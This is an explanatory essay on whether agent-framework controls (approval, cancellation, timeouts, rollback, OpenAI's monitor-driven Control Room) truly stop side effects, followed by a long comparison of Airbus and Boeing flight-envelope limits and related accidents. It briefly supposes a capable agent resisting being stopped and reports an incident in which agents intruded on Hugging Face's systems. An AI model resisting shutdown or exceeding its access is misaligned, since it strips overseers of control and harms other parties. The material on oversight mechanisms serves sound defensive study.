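Many developers build agents on a framework, a ready-made harness with controls for pausing a run until someone approves an action, cancelling a run, or ending it after a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls stop side effects as well as the loop. Khan set out four conditions that an operator would reasonably expect the controls to meet:

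- **B1 (approval):** no side effect under the control takes place between the pause and the decision.
- **B2 (rejection):** a rejected side effect never takes place.
- **B3 (resumption):** each intended side effect takes place at most once.
- **B4 (cancellation and timeout):** once the caller sees that the run has stopped, the run causes no further side effects.

Framework makers imply these conditions in their documentation but don't formally promise them. Khan therefore describes any failure as a mismatch with operators' expectations and leaves the makers to decide whether it is a bug.

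Khan counts a side effect as having taken place when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. The kettle refund therefore meets B4, since the payment request went out before the stop. The retry queue would break B4 if it sent a second request afterwards. Khan deliberately did not require a stop to undo or tidy up earlier actions, so a stop can meet all four conditions and still leave the shop with a payment that nobody recorded.

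### How six frameworks performed

Khan wrote small test programs that used no language model, because the controls are part of the framework. Each side effect was an entry in a log, which showed when and how many times it happened. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each test.

| Framework | Ran beside a paused approval | Repeated on resumption | Landed after cancellation | Landed after a timeout |
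|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not measured | Yes, from a separate thread | No, but see below |

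The most serious failure occurs when a framework runs several actions at once. Suppose the agent requests a £250 refund, which needs approval, and in the same turn requests an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email. If staff then reject the refund, the customer has already received a false promise. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action had this problem, which Khan calls a sibling leak. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no prior approval to bypass.

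Deciding faster won't let staff prevent side effects scheduled in the same step as the approval, because LangGraph finishes that step before it can accept a decision. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 such side effects took place during the pause. None of the 694 side effects that came after the approval, or in a later step, took place early.

Some frameworks can repeat an agent's actions when they resume it. Both versions of LangGraph rerun the interrupted step from the beginning. If one step pays a customer £40 and then asks staff to approve a £20 goodwill voucher, their approval restarts the step and the customer receives another £40. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's avoid this by saving completed work.

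Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote the tool. In all five Python frameworks, a tool in a separate thread kept running after the framework reported the run cancelled. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even this kind of tool finished its work, because JavaScript had no way to interrupt it. A shop could therefore break its cancel button just by rewriting a tool.

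The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. Some reported a timeout, but the side effect still happened afterwards. This could be expensive for the shop, since a harness may well retry the payment after a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, when the side effect had already happened. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which is less convenient but does not mislead the developer.

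Switching to more robust software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so it can recover from crashes. Temporal didn't repeat completed effects, but effects still occurred during pauses and after timeouts. They also occurred after cancellation unless the tool regularly checked in with the engine.

Some evidence suggests that these failures happen in real use. Khan found 13 incidents in the public issue trackers of three projects, including repeated effects and work that continued after cancellation. Some users also reported that a cancellation did not reach the deepest of several subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). No report described a side effect occurring during an approval pause, although operators could easily miss one or blame the tool.

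### How often models trigger the leak

A sibling leak can happen only when a model requests a consequential action alongside something else. Khan connected four live models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times on three tasks that tended to produce such combinations. Side effects leaked in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama-3.3-70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. Across a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o produced the combination in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

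Whenever a model produced the combination, the side effect leaked. This is less striking given that Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The random workflows suggest that developers can partly fix the problem by putting the approval directly before every action that depends on it. In the shop's case, those actions include the email as well as the refund.

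The models rarely caused the problem in ordinary tasks. Khan examined 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also contained a lookup. GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches with such actions, while the Claude model never did.

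The type of task seems to matter a lot. When Khan gave GPT-4o requests that called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. A request for a refund and a confirmation email is similar, and 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks require at least two consequential actions. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But a shop that relies on its model working step by step could lose that protection when it changes models.

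### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every side effect must pass. Before a tool acts, it submits a request with the identity of the run, a key for the intended effect (such as "refund order 1182") and a note of whether the effect needs approval. The gate then works through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
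3. If someone has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release, so it must not act if it can't reach the gate. The framework can still run its branches in the wrong order or leave a thread running after cancellation, but the thread's request fails at the gate. When Khan passed the same 1,200 live runs through the gate, nothing leaked. The gate also let legitimate τ-bench tasks finish, adding about a millisecond to each action that changed something.

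The guarantee holds only if every path to a side effect goes through the gate, a condition called complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect the email tool, the agent can still send emails during a pause. Khan's stronger versions use the operating system to block a tool's network access to anything except the gate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of an email. This form of sandboxing needs further rules for tools that act by writing to shared files. Khan also checked the gate's logic mathematically and compared it with the running code over 12 million operations without finding a mismatch. These checks are good evidence that the gate follows its rules, but they can't show that a particular team has connected all its tools.

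Even a fully connected gate would not have stopped the shop from paying for the kettle twice. The gate can't take back a payment it has already released. It also checks for duplicates only within a run, and a later session would normally count as a new run. The shop would need another check, such as a payment service that rejects a second refund for the same item.

If the shop names keys by order number and a customer returns two broken items from one order, the gate refuses the second refund as a duplicate. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect repeats. The second mistake is worse for the shop, because a wrongly refused refund at least produces an error that staff can see.

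### Replacing a plan

People often interrupt an agent to change its task. A customer might ask for a new kettle while the agent is still preparing a refund, and the harness then cancels the old request to the model and sends a new one. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how the server running the model handles such changes. In 18 trials with cancelled requests, the server still delivered 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the old plans. In another case, a replacement request waited 3.21 seconds for the server to reach a point where it could start the request.

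Their system, RETIRE, uses what they call versioned execution. Every request and piece of output carries a version number, and the server passes on output only from the current version. A change of plan has five stages:

1. **Advance:** the server makes the new version current and rejects any further output from the old one.
2. **Fence:** it starts no more work for the old version and prevents unfinished work from altering shared memory.
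3. **Align:** it finds the text that both plans share and checks that its stored calculations for that text are still valid.
4. **Resume:** it starts the new plan from those calculations.
5. **Reclaim:** it frees the remaining memory in the background.

RETIRE revokes the old plan's authority before the server selects what to keep, so leftover work can't be delivered during the handover. It reduced the wait for the new plan's first token by a median of 17.1% compared with cancelling and restarting. When Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the server delivered no obsolete output.

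RETIRE governs what leaves the model server. If the harness has already turned the old plan's output into a payment request, changing the version number on the server doesn't recall the request. A shop could also put a version number on every payment request, but the payment service would have to support rejecting requests with old numbers.

### Rolling back

After a bad stop, an operator might try to return the agent to an earlier point. The easiest way is to delete the latest turns from the conversation, but Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this doesn't undo file changes or requests sent to outside services. It could make matters worse for the refund agent. If staff rewind the conversation to just before the payment, the customer still has the £40, but the model no longer has any sign of the payment.

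A complete rollback has to cover the agent's files and long-term memory as well as its conversation. Files need their own saved copies, and Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which such copies restored an agent's files where rewinding the conversation failed. The harness must remove any notes the agent wrote to long-term memory during the abandoned attempt, or the agent may treat them as fact in a later session. Outside actions are the hardest to reverse, so some systems hold them in a buffer and check them before sending them.

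To save time, the model server stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed, and these can also remain after an attempt is abandoned. Shah and Kathrotia report an audit of seven families of open models in which these leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. An operator reading the conversation would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. The researchers expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open across the interruption, so many deployments may never encounter it.

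### What counts as a safe state

For high-risk systems, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", which requires more than ending the agent's loop. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the shop needs the same kind of stop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the Act is rarely specific enough to settle what a safe state is, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

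Perez compares agents with older machines. An escalator is generally safe once it stops, so anyone nearby may press the button. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause a leak, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. An agent can have both problems, and a sufficiently capable one may also resist being stopped.

By this comparison, the refund agent is closer to the chemical plant than to the escalator. Its safe state might be one in which no remaining process can send a payment, staff can see every payment whose outcome is unknown, and no unsent message promises a refund that staff have stopped. The harness could reach this state by blocking new payments, then checking the status of any already sent with the payment service, and only then ending the run. If the payment service is down, that check has to wait, and the shop needs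 a fallback in the meantime.

According to Perez, a stop also depends on who has the authority to order it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. In the July 2026 incident, for example, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it did not yet know they were responsible.

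Perez analysed about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories classified each incident independently, following rules that Perez had fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle for informational, economic and social harms was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agents, the technical means to intervene were usually missing.

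The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stop controls fail, because a case may never enter the database if an operator stops the system before it does any harm. Many of the incidents also involve deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, where "stopping the system" means something different from cancelling an agent's run. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system requires a judgement about events that didn't happen, and two language models may make the same mistakes in that judgement. The difference between kinds of harm is probably more useful than the overall rate, because it suggests that agent operators should start with the technical controls.

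Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. A shop that wants rules for half-finished refunds will therefore have to write its own.

### Halting a model's output

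Perez wrote in October 2026 that no leading AI developer's safety framework provided for halting a model already in operation. The following month, OpenAI described a system that does this for its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks jobs across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

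凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the mechanism in more detail. Monitoring models review the reasoning and actions of the model under training and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the server checks its permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the server temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the server refuses all requests that Control Room covers. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but not its public services, which have separate arrangements.

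This mechanism prevents further model output but does not recall actions the agent has already sent. A payment request that has reached the payment service would still go through, and a retry queue would keep running because it needs no new model output. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds could make seven more before the halt took effect.

Refusing requests whenever the control system fails makes sense for research on powerful models, where an interrupted job usually does less harm than an uncontrolled one. For the refund agent, the same rule could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. If the control system failed on a busy afternoon, every run would lose access to its model at once, and some would already have paid customers without updating their orders. The shop could reduce the damage by having ordinary code, rather than the model, record each payment as soon as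 the payment service confirms it.

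## Hard and soft limits on aircraft controls

The shop's £100 cap is a hard limit for the refund agent, but staff can approve a larger payment when they see a good reason. Aircraft makers disagree about whether pilots should be able to override the limits in their controls in a similar way. In normal operation, an Airbus airliner's computers keep the aircraft within certain limits, however hard the pilot pulls. A Boeing 777's computers give warnings and make the controls harder to move, but the pilot can still exceed the limits by pulling harder.

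### Lift, stall and load factor

Both makers use fly-by-wire controls. The pilot moves a stick or a control column, computers work out how the aircraft should respond, and electrical signals drive the actuators that move the control surfaces. A control law is the rule that relates the pilot's input to the aircraft's response.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Increasing it produces more lift up to a critical angle, beyond which the wing stalls, meaning that air stops flowing smoothly over it and lift drops. The load factor, n, is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in steady level flight, and pilots call a load factor of 2.5 "pulling 2.5 g".

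Speed determines which of the two a pilot has to worry about. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, derive the lowest speed at which a wing can produce a given load factor. Leaving out their allowance for uncertainty, it is

V = √(2nW / ρSC)

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the highest lift coefficient the wing reaches before it stalls. Stall speed therefore rises with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at about 190 knots when pulling 2.5 g. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls too hard will stall the aircraft before reaching 2.5 g, and well above it the pilot may overload the structure first.

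### Pulling fully back in an Airbus

Suppose the pilot of a fast-flying Airbus A320 sees high ground ahead and pulls the sidestick fully back. The flaps and landing gear are up and all systems are working, so the computers are using what Airbus calls normal law.

1. The stick commands a load factor. The nose rises until the wings produce 2.5 g, and the computers allow no more.
2. If the nose reaches 30° above the horizon, the computers stop it from rising further.
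3. Climbing costs speed, so the wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift. Once the angle passes a threshold, the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to the threshold and stays there.
4. If the pilot keeps the stick fully back, the angle can rise to a set maximum. This is generally smaller than the angle that gives the most lift, so the wing should not stall.
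5. Meanwhile, the aircraft retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust.

Lombaerts and colleagues give the load and pitch limits. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the switch to angle of attack in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), and a magazine article by Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, describes the automatic thrust. The maximum angle of attack varies with the aircraft's weight and flap setting, and was 17.5° in the accident the NTSB investigated.

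Bank has a soft limit at 33° and a hard limit at 67°. Up to 33°, the stick sets the roll rate, and the aircraft holds its bank when the pilot lets go. Beyond 33°, the stick sets the bank angle itself, so the pilot has to keep holding the stick over to maintain the bank. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 2.6 at 67°, so the bank and load limits roughly coincide.

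Airbus had another reason to protect the edges of the envelope. A conventional aircraft tends to return to the speed for which the pilot has trimmed it (adjusted it to fly without pressure on the controls). According to Niedermeier and Lambregts's *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, the Airbus control law removes this tendency because it holds the flight path and lets the speed drift. Certification rules require the tendency, so Airbus used the protections to restore it at the edges of the envelope. Removing the protections would give the pilot extra freedom in an emergency, but it would also remove this tendency.

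### Pulling fully back in a Boeing 777

Boeing reproduced the conventional behaviour in software. If a 777 pilot pulls back and the aircraft slows, it tends to return to its trimmed speed unless the pilot keeps pulling. Trimming would normally remove the force, but the computers prevent trimming below a set minimum speed, so the pilot has to pull continuously to fly slower than that. Close to the stall, each further movement of the column takes more force, and the automatic trim stops helping. The pilot also sees and hears warnings. A pilot who keeps pulling anyway can stall the aircraft, or exceed 2.5 g if it is flying fast enough.

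A 777 pilot can exceed the soft limits by pushing or pulling the column hard enough, without a special override. The aircraft also has a guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control.

| Quantity | Airbus, normal law | Boeing 777, normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 to 2.5 g with flaps and gear up | Pilot can exceed 2.5 g |
| Angle of attack | Fixed maximum for each configuration | Force rises near the stall, but the pilot can continue |
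| Pitch | 15° down to 30° up | No separate protection listed by Niedermeier and Lambregts |
| Bank | Pilot must hold the stick over beyond 33°; stops at 67° | Control wheel pushes back beyond a boundary |
| High speed | Nose rises, and the pilot cannot prevent it | Pilot must keep pushing, and cannot trim the force away |

Airbus and Boeing both combine hard and soft limits, so Airways Magazine oversimplifies when it describes Airbus' limits as ones that pilots cannot override under any circumstances and Boeing's as a guide that they need not follow. Airbus' full set of limits applies only in normal law, and certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. Even in normal law, the 33° bank threshold works like a soft limit inside a hard one, because the pilot can pass it only with continued effort. Boeing's soft protection against stalling includes a hard limit on trim speed. The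 makers' actual disagreement is about whether a pilot should be able to pass the last limit.

### The case for hard limits

Evans reported on a debate between John Lauber, who ran Airbus' safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who directed aircraft evaluation at the Air Line Pilots Association. Lauber began with the two biggest causes of fatal accidents, which were flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and losing control in flight. A pilot facing either may have only seconds to get the most performance from the aircraft. Evans wrote that the difference between survival and death in most collisions with the ground is about 100 feet.

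The best performance lies close to the stall and the structural limit. A pilot who approaches these limits by feel may stop short and lose more height than necessary, or go too far and lose control. If computers can hold the aircraft near the limits more accurately, the pilot can pull the controls fully back at once without judging how hard to pull. Lauber said that pilots who do this lose less height than they would flying manually.

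Lauber also argued that if Airbus added an override button, pilots would have to learn when to use it, and that there were no data on which to base that training. An airline pilot can spend a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, and few experience anything close to 2.5 g in training. Another half g could also turn an approaching stall into an actual one.

The argument depends heavily on where the maker sets the limits. With the usual 50% structural margin, wings designed for 2.5 g should withstand about 3.75 g. A pilot who pulls fully back at high speed therefore gets the maximum load that Airbus allows, which is less than the structure could withstand. The computers also need correct speed and angle-of-attack data, which they do not always have.

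### The case for soft limits

Rogers' case relied on that structural margin. Pulling more than 3.8 g may damage an aircraft, but flying into a mountain will almost certainly destroy it. If the pilot can miss the mountain only by exceeding the limit, risking damage is the better choice.

The other main premise is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Lauber conceded that they had probably missed some circumstances. Rogers pointed out that Airbus had written a control law for abnormal attitudes, so its own engineers expected an aircraft to leave the normal envelope occasionally. Rogers suggested that severe wake turbulence could be one cause, and thought the pilot should have the final say because the pilot is ultimately responsible for the flight. The proposal was to add a button on the sidestick that would raise the limit to 3 g on the first press and 3.5 g on the second.

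How much would the extra g help? By the stall formula, an aircraft has to fly at almost 1.9 times its level stall speed to produce 3.5 g. At 1.3 times that speed it stalls at about 1.7 g, so the button would be useless to a pilot flying slowly. For a faster aircraft, we can estimate the height it loses while levelling off from a descent at angle γ as

h = (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This assumes constant speed and a load factor that the aircraft reaches immediately. At 300 knots and a 10° descent, levelling off takes about 80 feet at 2.5 g and 48 feet at 3.5 g. Thirty feet could be enough to clear a ridge. But the aircraft is descending at 88 feet per second, so a pilot who hesitated for half a second over how hard to pull would lose more height than the extra g could save.

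This favours hard limits in shallow descents if they make pilots react sooner. Lauber asserted that they do, but Evans' article contains no data to confirm it. In a steep dive at high speed, the extra g saves much more height, so Rogers' argument is stronger.

### China Airlines 006

Supporters of soft limits cite a steep dive in which the crew exceeded 5 g and survived. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The aircraft was an older design without fly-by-wire protection. Evans writes that the autopilot reached its limit and disconnected itself, but the NTSB found in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) that the captain disconnected it.

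The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it countered the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel further and further left. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not notice the wheel turning. When the wheel reached the autopilot's limit of 22.9°, the aircraft began rolling slowly to the right. By the time the captain took over, it had banked 64°. It then fell 10,310 feet in 33 seconds, its nose as much as 69° below the horizon, and rolled almost all the way round. The crew were in cloud and became disoriented.

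The flight recorder showed peaks of 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,000 feet. The loads tore off large parts of the horizontal tail, but the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The flight shows that one airliner could survive twice its design load, but it is much weaker evidence that the crew needed to pull so hard. After the second peak, the airspeed dropped below 110 knots, far less than the 155 knots at which the aircraft would stall in level flight. The captain stabilised the aircraft only after it came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and the horizon was visible. By the formula above, an aircraft in a vertical dive at 400 knots needs about 7,200 feet to level off at 2.5 g and 3,100 feet at 5.1 g. An aircraft at 19,000 feet had room for either pull-out. This is only a rough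 illustration, because much of the speed data from the dive is unreliable.

Lauber replied that an Airbus would never have entered the dive. As the speed fell, its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and lowered the nose to regain speed. His argument is plausible, but it concerns automation that acts before an upset and does not show that a 2.5 g limit would have been harmless during one. The NTSB focused on why the engine lost thrust and why the crew lost control. It finished its report two years before the A320 entered service, and its findings do not show how an aircraft with hard limits would have fared.

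### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 shortly after take-off from New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, much earlier than the checklist called for. According to the NTSB, this kept the aircraft in normal law with its protections working.

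In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall, and from 150 feet down the angle-of-attack protection was active. The captain flared, pulling the stick back to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, and held it fully back for the last two seconds. Even so, the angle of attack at touchdown was between 13° and 14°, about 3.5° below the maximum.

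A further feature of the control law kept the aircraft from responding fully to the captain's input. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes the NTSB's performance study on this cause. The feature damps phugoids, slow oscillations in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. The FAA wrote in *Airbus SAS A320-214* that the protection "inhibited the flare".

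The accident supports part of the case for hard limits. The NTSB concluded that the captain could pull fully back without risking a stall, which would have been very dangerous so close to the water. But pulling fully back did not produce the maximum angle of attack. Airbus' training did not cover this, and the NTSB recommended that it should.

A soft-limit aircraft would not necessarily have landed more gently. The NTSB blamed the hard touchdown partly on low airspeed, and a pilot free to use the remaining 3.5° might have softened it or might have stalled. Investigators had pilots attempt the ditching in a simulator, aiming for a descent angle of 0.5° at touchdown. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, the angle was between 1.5° and 3.6°, compared with 3.4° in the accident. An Airbus test pilot managed 0.2° by arriving fast and levelling off just above the water. These trials used the A320's design,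 so they don't show how Boeing's would have performed.

A soft-limit design might have helped earlier by making the captain aware of the low speed. The A320's stick gives no physical sign that the aircraft is slow, and repeated ground-proximity alerts probably suppressed its spoken speed warning. In a 777, the captain would have had to pull against a growing force. The NTSB did not test whether a pilot under such stress would have noticed that force and acted on it.

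### What the accident rates show

Airbus' *Accident Rates* gives a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents that is 91% lower for the fourth generation of airliners, which introduced envelope protection, than for the third. By the end of 2025, the fourth generation had made more than 293 million flights, with no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade. Airbus also reports an older figure, an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but does not explain how it calculated this.

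The drop is large, but envelope protection was not the only thing that changed. The overall rate of fatal accidents has fallen steadily for decades, and Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits both continuous small improvements and new generations of aircraft. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) has sections on both safety culture and technology. Fourth-generation flights are also more recent on average, so they will have benefited from later improvements in training, maintenance and air traffic control. A fairer test would compare the two generations in the same years and at similar airlines.

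Some of the reduction probably comes from the protection, which should prevent stalls. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport aircraft between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths. None of the accidents involved fly-by-wire aircraft. However, the count does not adjust for how much each type flew, and two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled soon afterwards when sensor faults disabled their protection.

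We can't tell from the 89% and 91% figures whether hard limits are safer than soft ones, because the figures cover more than Airbus' own aircraft. *Airbus Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents* covers Western-built jets in general, and Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among airliners with envelope protection. A reduction across all of them is evidence for envelope protection of either kind.

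Separating the figures by maker would not help much, because the accidents are so rare. If neither design had a fatal loss-of-control accident in ten years, we cannot tell from those years which is safer. Even zero accidents in 10 million flights is statistically compatible with a true rate of 0.3 per million. The fleets are also very different. In Niedermeier and Lambregts' figures, Airbus had delivered 6,318 fly-by-wire airliners and Boeing 1,011, and most of the Airbus aircraft were smaller models that typically make more and shorter flights.

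### Simulator studies

Simulator studies don't have to wait for rare accidents. Those that Niedermeier and Lambregts review mostly compare control laws that hold the flight path, as Airbus' does, with laws that return the aircraft to its trimmed speed, as Boeing's does, a property called speed stability. Mooij found a small handling advantage for a law without speed stability. Field found that pilots had no clear preference but controlled airspeed less well without speed stability. In Gautrey's study, pilots increasingly favoured laws without it as they got used to them, because they reduced the workload on approach. None of these results shows what happens when a pilot reaches a limit.

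A 2010 study by DLR, the German aerospace centre, comes closer. Pilots flew an A330 simulator on approach through the wake of another aircraft, the kind of disturbance Rogers thought might require an override. Many of them made the upset worse by moving the stick too hard and too abruptly, even though they knew a wake encounter was possible. This somewhat supports Lauber's worry about what ordinary pilots would do with more authority. But DLR did not vary the limits, and a disturbance on approach is milder than the upset Rogers had in mind.

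To compare the two designs directly, researchers would have to give the same pilots the same simulated aircraft and emergencies, and change only whether the final limit was hard or soft. They could then measure the height lost, the number of stalls and the peak load. They would also need to include emergencies that the limits' designers had not planned for, because Rogers' argument depends on them.

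Lombaerts and colleagues tested a design that combines features of both. It keeps limits in the control law, recalculates them during the flight, and lets the pilot feel them through the stick, unlike the conventional Airbus sidestick. Airline crews flew difficult approaches and landings with it in a simulator at Delft, and the researchers reported that it helped the crews significantly.

Recalculating the limits matters because Airbus' maximum angle of attack is fixed for each configuration and isn't adjusted for damage or ice. Ice on the wings can cause a stall at a much smaller angle. A pilot who trusted the protection and pulled the stick fully back could then stall the aircraft, even if every computer worked as designed.

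## When an aircraft's protection loses its own sensors

Envelope protection depends on measurements. Stall protection on an Airbus uses the angle of attack, measured by small vanes on the fuselage. The aircraft calculates its airspeed from the air pressure in forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. Ice can jam the vanes or block the tubes. Protection may then disappear while the crew still rely on it, or it may act on false data and push the nose down when nothing is wrong.

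### From normal law to direct law

The protections of normal law survive any single system failure, according to Airbus, but certain multiple failures make the computers switch to a simpler law. The table follows the description of the A330 by BEA, the French accident investigator. The one exception is the trigger for direct law, which the Flight Safety Foundation gives for the A320.

| Law | Trigger | What the stick commands | Protection left |
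|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None (ordinary operation) | Load factor and roll rate | All |
| Alternate 1 | Certain faults in the control system | Load factor and roll rate | Load factor, sometimes with weaker speed protection |
| Alternate 2 | Certain faults, including airspeeds that disagree | Load factor in pitch, control surfaces directly in roll | Load factor, with weaker speed protection in some versions |
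| Direct | Failure of all three air data computers | Control surfaces directly | None |

The triggers depend on the aircraft type. An A320 goes to alternate law when two air data computers fail and to direct law when the third fails, while an A330 that rejects all three airspeeds goes to alternate 2 law.

In every version of alternate law, a message on the central display includes the words "PROT LOST", even though the load factor limit still works. Only a small red flag beside the speed scale explicitly shows which version the aircraft is in. The pilots therefore have to remember which limits each version keeps, probably while dealing with the failure that caused the change.

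### How three sensors vote

Airliners carry three of each critical sensor so that two good ones can outvote a bad one. The A330's flight control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeeds. If the readings are 60, 270 and 272 knots, the computers reject the 60 and average the other two. If those two later drift too far apart, the computers can't identify the correct one, so they reject both and switch to alternate 2. They also switch to alternate 2 if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second, because a drop that sudden suggests several probes are blocked.

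On the A320 family, the computers compare each angle-of-attack reading with the average of all three and reject any that differs too much from it, according to BFU (2015), the German accident investigator. Suppose two sensors freeze at 4.5° while the third correctly reads 1.5°. The average is 3.5°, so each frozen sensor is 1° away from it and the correct one is 2° away. In general, if the two frozen sensors agree and the third differs from them by d, the third is 2d/3 from the average and the frozen ones are d/3 from it. As the disagreement grows, the computers therefore reject the correct sensor first. As long as they accept both of the first two sensors, they use only those two in their calculations.

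Voting works well when sensors fail independently. If each vane had a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing on a given flight, at least two of the three would freeze on about 3 flights in 100 million. That figure no longer holds if one cause can freeze two vanes at once. The shop would have the same problem if it checked refunds against three copies of its order database and two of them came from last night's backup.

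### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably entered the pitot probes faster than the heaters could melt them. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a version of alternate 2 law that kept only the load factor limit.

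Such blockages generally clear within a minute or two. In this case, the left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right for at most 61. BEA found that similar events had not endangered an aircraft as long as its speed, pitch and thrust stayed about the same. But the co-pilot flying the aircraft raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet.

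Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back. Normal law would have kept the angle of attack below the stall, but the aircraft was in alternate law, and the angle rose past 40°. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

The stall warning then became misleading. The vanes need enough airflow to measure the angle of attack, so the computers discard their readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below that level, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds although the aircraft was still stalled. About half a minute later, the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. The angle of attack decreased, the measurements became valid again, and the warning returned. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have responded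 by pulling back, which silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The warning had sounded for 54 seconds before it stopped, so this reversal does not explain why the crew stalled the aircraft. BEA thought that by the time it stopped, only a very purposeful crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. Neither co-pilot had mentioned the warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning began, and BEA could not rule out that they never identified the new sound. The co-pilot flying may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed.

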